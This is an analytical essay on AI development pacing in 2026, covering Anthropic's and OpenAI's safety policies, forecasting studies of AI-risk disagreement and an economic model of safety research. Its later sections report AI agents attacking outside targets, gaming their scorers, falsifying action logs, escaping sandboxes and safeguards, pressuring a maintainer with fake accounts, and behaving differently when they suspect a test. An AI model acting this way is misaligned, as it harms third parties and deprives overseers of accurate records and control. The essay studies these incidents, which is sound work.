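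Shakeel Hashim of Transformer accepted some of this logic but replied that Anthropic's "cannot" meant "will not". The pledges were supposed to help governments impose rules on everyone, and in his view their failure proved that voluntary commitments do not work. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. They value the new Risk Reports, in which the company has to explain why it went ahead with a model, including some that it uses only internally. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They add that a company that blames the lack of common rules ought to campaign harder for them.

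OpenAI had made its commitments conditional earlier. Under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, the company would stop developing any model whose risk remained "critical" after it had applied safeguards. In April 2025 it revised the framework and reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It said it would publicly announce any such change. Both companies' promises therefore depended on the behaviour of the rivals whose competition was most likely to lead them to break those promises.

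Anthropic soon reached one of its own thresholds, for AI that automates research. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, models meet the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other way to meet it is for AI to have probably doubled the pace of progress, so that developers achieve in one year what used to take two. For example, if computing power and efficiency would each normally triple in a year, their combined effect would grow 9-fold, and at double the pace it would grow 81-fold.

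*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November, Anthropic had announced that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Before February, Anthropic would have had to pause if it reached a new level without the required safeguards, unless it invoked the exception. Under the present policy, it instead plans to carry out ambitious security projects, keep and analyse detailed logs of its AI development, and publish reports that at least one independent expert reviews. None of these measures stops the research, though they may be useful.

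### From testing to pacing

In June 2026 Amodei was still asking mainly for mandatory tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that he thought governments might need tougher rules later.

In July he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and senior staff at Google. It calls for an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing these methods without waiting for the government.

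Some of the opposition may have come from different forecasts. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz complains that people who want AI to go "fast" often imagine progress that is very quick by historical standards but much slower than the signatories expect. If AI is about to make AI research several times faster, a government could slow the field considerably and still leave it moving faster than some accelerationists had hoped.

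Both leading companies then slowed down after accidents. In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test. The company used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments where it tests models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before they could go back.

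Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for going further. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, which he took as a warning to every developer. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
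2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law might stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He still thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, and compared studying alignment in the models of that time to studying human psychology in bacteria. Models can now deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers have something to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable defence for laboratory research, but governments could have used the time too. Kaplan had hoped for legislation or a treaty by 2026, and a slower start might have left more time to negotiate one.

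According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX quickly backed the September essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously. Goertzel, a longtime AI researcher, was sceptical. Backing the essay did not commit anyone to a slower schedule, but later that month OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

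It also helped that people could support pacing without agreeing on what it was. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) finds pacing more attractive than a pause, after which development might resume in worse conditions, but complains that nobody has defined it. After the August pause, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defined it as companies taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and said it need not be a fixed delay (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Somebody would still have to decide which standards are reasonable and when a company has met them.

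Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, used the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" to pitch pacing to people who care mainly about speed. The slogan adapts a military saying that people who don't rush make fewer mistakes and so finish sooner. The events of the summer support it a little, since both companies lost weeks of training to incidents that better safeguards might have prevented. But a few weeks is small next to the year or two that Amodei would like to gain. Pacing would look like the faster route to an accelerationist only if they expected much worse accidents, or a harsh public reaction to them.

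### What Amodei proposed and did in November

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law on companies at or near the frontier and described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The table pairs each principle with Anthropic's closest current practice.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes a Risk Report every three to six months |
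| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block a release, training or internal use | Seeks outside review of its Risk Reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Gives such access to METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| Speed limit | A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Waits 14 days |
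| Pacing | No training or deployment of models above set capability levels without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed its next model's pretraining and paused general releases of new frontier models |

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, which Amodei regards as a matter of degree. In passages Lifland quotes, Amodei points out that companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, each AI would build its successor without any human understanding the process. During the waiting period, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Under Anthropic's own 14-day version, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work.

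Governments could also pace AI by limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, explains that Amodei is open to this but prefers blocking models that lack adequate safeguards, because that would give companies a reason to make them safer. Lifland prefers limits on computing power. He supports giving the government the power to block a model, but expects that officials using it will have to make contested judgment calls, because no one can yet measure the risks well.

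Anthropic's biggest sacrifice is probably its delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leaders.

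Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only days. Both could be right, because if a company's rivals keep training and its own research continues, it can give up a good part of its lead without slowing the field much.

Parekh notes that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to keep them. That matters less given that the company's written policy seems to have been a poor guide to what it would do. It dropped its promise to pause in February, then delayed training twice before the end of the year. Accidents and growing fear of recursive self-improvement seem to have had more influence on its decisions. That influence could fade if a competitor pulled ahead or several months passed without an accident.

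Later the same day, OpenAI's Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, similarly called for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence and for shared safety standards, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). But Amodei's speed limit would restrict self-improvement, which companies already find useful. Constantin reports that the day before his essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement with a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models.

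### Who should decide

Karpf thinks the industry should not set its own pace, even if Amodei is sincere. He is particularly scornful of the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf argues that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators whom a company invites in are more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

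Evaluators' pay is another difficulty. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Paying evaluators similar salaries may require money from people with a stake in the company, but if evaluators earn a fifth as much, many will end up applying to work there.

The November proposals partly answer this criticism. Under the law that Amodei wants, companies would have to admit evaluators, and the government could block a dangerous model. Requiring evaluators would not by itself determine who pays them. Karpf could also object that the rules resemble what Anthropic already does, and would therefore cost its rivals more. But the race to the top is meant to get rivals to do what Anthropic does, so the rules would resemble Anthropic's practices whether Amodei was acting from conscience or from self-interest.

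Rules that would hurt Anthropic are a better test of Amodei's motives. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and he opposes letting a company escape liability for harm just because it followed the rules. Both positions expose Anthropic to extra costs. But Karpf observes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale, which went ahead in November.

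Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspected a commercial motive, since spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not impress customers or investors. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when it announced its delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have decided that caution is profitable, as Amodei's theory predicts, or expected the delay to cost very little. Rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread that weekend, so the rise is weak evidence for either explanation. If caution turns out to be profitable, more companies will probably copy it, but nobody will be able to tell from it how much profit Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

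Many safety advocates no longer give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. Several prominent researchers broke with it in 2026, some arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, the drawback that Amodei himself concedes. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but for now the company would make that judgment about its own work.

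## What studies of the disagreement have found

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk to look together for evidence that could change their minds about the danger. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that two months of discussion brought the sides only slightly closer.

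### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Critics suggested that the groups had not argued for long enough, or that nobody present could make the case for concern well. The institute designed the new study partly to test those explanations.

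The researchers chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. For the other side, they wanted 11 people likely to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The researchers counted only extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, as an existential catastrophe. Many safety advocates would also include a future in which people survive but AI has permanently taken control.

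Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarize the other's views. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

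Even that change had little to do with the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said one reason was that society was responding to AI risk, or would respond, better than they had assumed. Another had come to think it more likely that AI would take over without killing everyone.

### How the study measured a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the risk of catastrophe if it was. The researchers could then calculate the risk if the answer was no, because a consistent person's present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is.

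Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate must fall to 15.7%, since 35% of 28 plus 65% of 15.7 is 20. Her estimate therefore has a 35% chance of rising by 8 points and a 65% chance of falling by 4.3, an average change of 5.6 points.

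The study uses a logarithmic version of this average, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk and often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. When an estimate changes from b to a, the size of the change is

D = a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

With base-10 logarithms, Alice's D is 0.0080 if the answer is yes and 0.0027 if it is no. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.0045. If she could learn for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, the average would be 0.217, so her question gives her about 2% as much information as certainty would. The most informative questions for the worried group also scored about 2%.

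### How much of the gap the best questions explained

The most useful question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant, this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other that would be resolved by 2030.

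In a typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk at 0.2% and a worried participant called Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If testers found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would widen to 30.3 points. If they did not, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. The researchers gave "yes" a 22% chance, a compromise between the two participants' forecasts. On average the gap would then be about 21.7 points, one point less than before. (The study gives 21.48, apparently by applying the 5.35% reduction on its logarithmic scale to the gap in points.)

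The best short-term question would close only about 5% of the gap, and most of that would come from worried people becoming less worried if nothing alarming turned up. That figure is an average, and a sceptic might still react strongly to a surprise. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, if testers found the abilities, but saw only a 1% chance that they would. The researchers asked about one event at a time, so they could not tell how people would respond to several alarming events together.

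The table gives median answers to five of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with each other the way one person's answers would be.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried | Chance: sceptics | Worried group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
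| Countries enforce a pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% / 21.8% | 0.09% / 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The second row is poor evidence that a pause by itself would more than halve the risk. Most participants seem to have imagined the whole world in which a pause happens, and governments that could enforce a pause together would probably be careful in other ways too.

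Faster growth might not do much to settle the disagreement either. When the researchers asked what it would mean if the global economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten participants thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk, and four of neither. Some took such growth as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI was coming.

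### Longer horizons

The groups looked much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in human well-being.

| When AI first causes such a disaster | Worried group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
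| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But they differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future: the worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought slow progress in robotics, slow adoption and many awkward tasks would hold AI back.

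The expected timing of trouble matters more to a decision about speed than the total risk over a thousand years. A sceptic who expects trouble in 2300 may see little use in slowing down now, unless the safety research done in the meantime would still be useful then.

Some of the disagreement was about how to reason. Sceptics tended to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. If an outcome requires five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%, whether that outcome is extinction or survival. A person's estimate of the risk therefore depends heavily on which outcome they treat as the default, and no forecasting question that resolves by 2030 tests that assumption directly.

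### Who and what the study left out

Each group had 11 people, chosen because they disagreed, so the ranking of many questions could be due to chance. Some answers were also unstable. On a question about two escalating disasters caused by AI, the worried group's median estimate of the risk if those disasters happened was 37% when participants spent about ten minutes on it and 17% when they spent about an hour.

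The sceptics were not accelerationists. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die just as they would to a 25% chance. Tomas, in the earlier example, also put the risk at 1% but wanted to build at once.

If Tomas and Leila had taken part, the study would have recorded them as agreeing, since both would have answered 1%. A risk estimate does not show whether someone gives weight to future people, or how much danger they would accept to get cures sooner. To find that out, researchers would have to give everyone the same risk estimate and ask what they would choose.

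### Larger panels and the first answers

The Forecasting Research Institute has since moved to larger groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, that surveys experts and the public each month about AI's future abilities and effects on society. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the panel repeated a question from its first survey for the first time, about AI's impact by 2040. Repeating questions lets researchers see whether forecasts change as evidence comes in, though a survey does not make opponents argue with each other.

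In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a check on the short-term forecasts from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that then occurred. Superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the sceptics' timing less. But their low estimates of extinction risk also depend on how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well people would respond to danger, which benchmarks don't measure.

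At least one of the study's questions now has an answer. The question was whether by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, was found with AI in November 2026. A panel makes the formal decision, but the answer is almost certainly yes.

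The participants forecast that this would hardly change their views on risk, and the worried group expected to be slightly less worried if it happened. They may have misjudged their own reactions. Worried participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several changed their estimates that same spring because of how governments and the public were responding.

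The question about METR looks harder to settle. The attacks by OpenAI's agents and the unauthorized actions of Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 are relevant, but a "yes" requires testers to conclude that models have all three abilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also found the wording unclear. Avoiding shutdown might mean only that new copies start when one stops, or it might mean breaking into secure computing clusters. A sceptic could accept a "yes" in the first sense and still see no reason to worry.

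Another question is whether AI will forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters in a 2030 contest. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still led individual AI systems on one leaderboard. It argues against trusting claims that AI has caught up when they are based on past events, because information about the outcomes can leak into the test.

### Agreement between two rival groups of authors

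Two widely read works published in April 2025 set out opposite expectations. The scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, describes AI automating its own development and transforming the world within years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The forecasters had also struggled to find good short-term cruxes.

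In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published a joint text, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement. Both sides say that alignment is unsolved and that people should not let current AIs run critical systems. They want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and governments to watch for rapid AI self-improvement happening in secret. They also agree that AI as capable as top humans at virtually everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade, but they disagree about how likely that is.

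Both rival camps expected that AI would probably be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast already looks doubtful after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground is hard to find. In their view, AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, so institutions have many chances to shape both. The other side expects sufficiently capable AI to overcome most obstacles to its adoption. They warn that combining parts of the two accounts risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge".

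The sides even disagree about what their main disagreements are. Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, puts great weight on recursive self-improvement, but Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discuss it because they think the main limits on AI lie outside its technical design. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that adoption will be slow and that people can control advanced AI without aligning it.

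Narayanan and Kapoor allow more room for a middle position than their warning suggests. They say their arguments about the economy and about safety overlap so little that a person can consistently accept one set and reject the other. Someone could expect most businesses to adopt AI slowly and still fear a misaligned model inside the company that built it. They also consider agreement on policy more important than agreement on beliefs. People who expect very different results from an independent audit can still want companies to allow one.

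## Whether extra time makes AI safer

In the example of the one-year delay, Mira and Tomas agreed that another year of safety research would remove a fifth of the risk. Nobody knows the real figure. Amodei is hopeful about what an extra year or two would achieve, while Lifland and Yudkowsky are much less hopeful. They disagree about how productive safety research is, and about whether a month of it achieves more when researchers have a more capable model to study. If extra time did not make AI safer, most of the case for pacing would fail, even if the danger were as great as Yudkowsky believes.

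### State hazard and step hazard

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model around this unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the model, a government wants to promise to cap the chance of catastrophe, defined as losing control of AI for good, in any one month. It also wants to promise to limit how many months late any new capability may arrive, so that a foreign rival does not take the lead.

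The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. A lab's compute doubles every six months, and the lab gives 50% of it to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Better AI speeds up capability research, so the lab makes half of the capability gain in the last three months.

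Gan separates two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from running a model, and it builds up for as long as the model runs. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far the lab advances, not on how fast. If F is the level of capability and Ḟ the speed at which it rises, the total hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard, k is the hazard of each unit of progress, and S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both hazards for the current model and every later one.

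A lab that makes the same progress at half the speed faces the same total risk from the advances themselves (step hazard). But it faces twice the risk that accumulates over time (state hazard), because it spends twice as long with each model. Slowing down helps only if the lab learns enough in the meantime to offset the added risk. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, holding capability research to about 8% of compute would raise the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points.

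The value of one more month follows from the same reasoning. Let m be the safety knowledge gained in a month, A all the hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. A month's pause then lowers the total hazard by about

m · A − w

Gan starts from a 75% risk at full speed, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. At the beginning of the period, an extra month reduces that hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the risk from 75% to about 72%. By month 16, an extra month increases the hazard, because the current model has become dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

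### 5.8 halvings in 30 months

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, so catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6% each. To meet it, safety research must cut the hazard by a factor of about 57, or roughly 5.8 halvings.

If all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, made up of the 18 that development takes anyway and a permitted delay of 12. Whatever order the lab does things in, the government can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30).

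Productivity would have to be above 0.57 of the assumed value, because 0.57 leaves no compute for building the final model. In Gan's workable plan, the lab does only safety research for a year and then "replays" normal development. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can repeat the original research programme with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If it puts all the rest into safety, it keeps both promises as long as productivity is at least 0.69. Gan cannot say whether any plan would succeed if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

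| Plan | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Value of services lost over five years | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | None | 75% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 13% | 8% at 0.69; 2% at 1 |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% of compute into safety | 1 | 4.1% | 8% at 1 |
| Learn for 12 months, then put the usual 5% into safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% at 1 |

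The safest plan is harsher than its 13% loss over five years suggests, because customers would get nothing for two and a half years. The loss is that small only because compute would grow so much by the end that the later services would be worth far more. No AI company could survive that gap on its own revenue, so a government that wanted this plan would probably have to pay for it.

The monthly ceiling also gives less protection than it seems to. A lab that ran at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's plans are much safer because their hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end.

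### Where the numbers come from

Almost all the important inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75% and the year of permitted delay. It also judged that the 75% would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan assumes this policy is equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that a month of research at the usual 5% of compute must remove 8.3% of all later hazard for the pause to give the same result. That 8.3% is his central number, and it depends on both the group's guess and his own assumption.

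At that rate, research removes 64% of the hazard in a year, which is near the fast end of Bostrom's tables. Other people estimate the danger at far below 75%. Gan reports that a lower figure would leave the minimum productivity at 0.57, but that is because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling instead stays fixed and all the hazards are a tenth as large, full speed carries a risk of about 13%. The lab then needs only 2.5 halvings, which take 7.4 months, and the minimum productivity drops to 0.25. Someone who thinks the danger is modest could accept the whole model and conclude that a government can easily keep both promises.

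The model includes no danger after AI surpasses top experts, on the assumption that such an AI, if still under control, could help align its successors. A pessimist would object to this cutoff. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, expect the worst danger to come after that point. Gan also assumes that the lab obeys and that officials can measure the hazard, though nobody can currently measure it.

### Whether to wait for a better model to study

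Amodei says researchers now have models worth studying, and Bostrom would wait for the finished system before pausing. Gan models the conditions under which waiting would be better, comparing different start dates for a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability compute into safety research. A later start could be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if methods developed on early models stop working on later ones.

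| Productivity of research by the end of the period | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

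Waiting lowers the risk noticeably only when both things are true, and then by just three points. An immediate pause does well in every row because the early model is fairly safe to hold and nearly all the danger comes later. Bostrom reached a different answer partly because he assumed that the finished system would raise productivity much more and that holding it would pose no danger.

A monthly ceiling can force a later start, though. With the assumptions in the bottom row and a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, a pause works only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then, too much of what the lab learns during the pause goes out of date, and after that the lab has already broken the ceiling. Officials would have to recognize this window of about ten weeks while AI was advancing faster than ever.

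An accelerationist could fairly object that the main scenario assumes better models make capability research ten times as fast for the same compute but don't speed up safety research at all. If AI were as good at alignment work as at the rest of AI research, full speed would be less dangerous than Gan supposes. There is relevant evidence from 2026, but it comes from incidents and tests that weren't designed to measure productivity in safety research.

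### What the incidents of 2026 taught

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began while OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that an error had made impossible, and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. The agents also worked on falsifying records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all of them small.

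The model most responsible for the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Huang's rule about releases would therefore not have prevented the attack.

The incident supports Amodei's view that there is now something to study, since researchers could not have observed hundreds of copies of GPT-4 conspiring. But it was hard to study. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were so long that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. As models produce more material and learn to tamper with it, people may learn less from a month of research. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and thought it might be the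 last one people get.

The other major incident that month happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it sent malicious code to a software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real harm resulted.

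AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking, so Willison, a software developer, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets. The attacks may be unsurprising given what the model was able to do, but its reasons for them were more troubling. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. The model often decided on invalid grounds that the people it was attacking were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. These findings count against Barnett's argument from GPT-4's moral reasoning.

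Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company had described both faults in documents published with earlier models. Researchers had therefore found the faults before July but had not fixed them, and a measure of safety productivity that counted discoveries would not have distinguished finding faults from fixing them.

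Security was easier to improve. AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests in August, tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This small pause clearly improved security in about two months, although it did not change the models' aims.

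### Better behaviour, harder monitoring

Newer models then behaved much better in tests. Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That drop amounts to 3.7 halvings, which would take almost eleven months at Gan's fastest rate of learning. Mythos 5.2 came out only about four months after the July incident. If bad behaviour in this test were a good measure of hazard, safety research would be far more productive than Gan assumes.

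But the newer model may simply be better at noticing tests. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how much treating situations as tests changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

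For suspicion alone to explain the whole fall, Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test in roughly 92% of the sandbox scenarios, assuming it behaves perfectly when suspicious and as badly as Mythos 5 otherwise. The 43% in Anthropic's audits is much too low. But in a test by AISI, an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation 96% of the time, which would be enough. These figures come from different tests, and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. Opus 5.5 left the sandbox almost as rarely (3.3%), though suspicion influenced it less often in the audits. I would guess that much of the improvement is real, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell how much.

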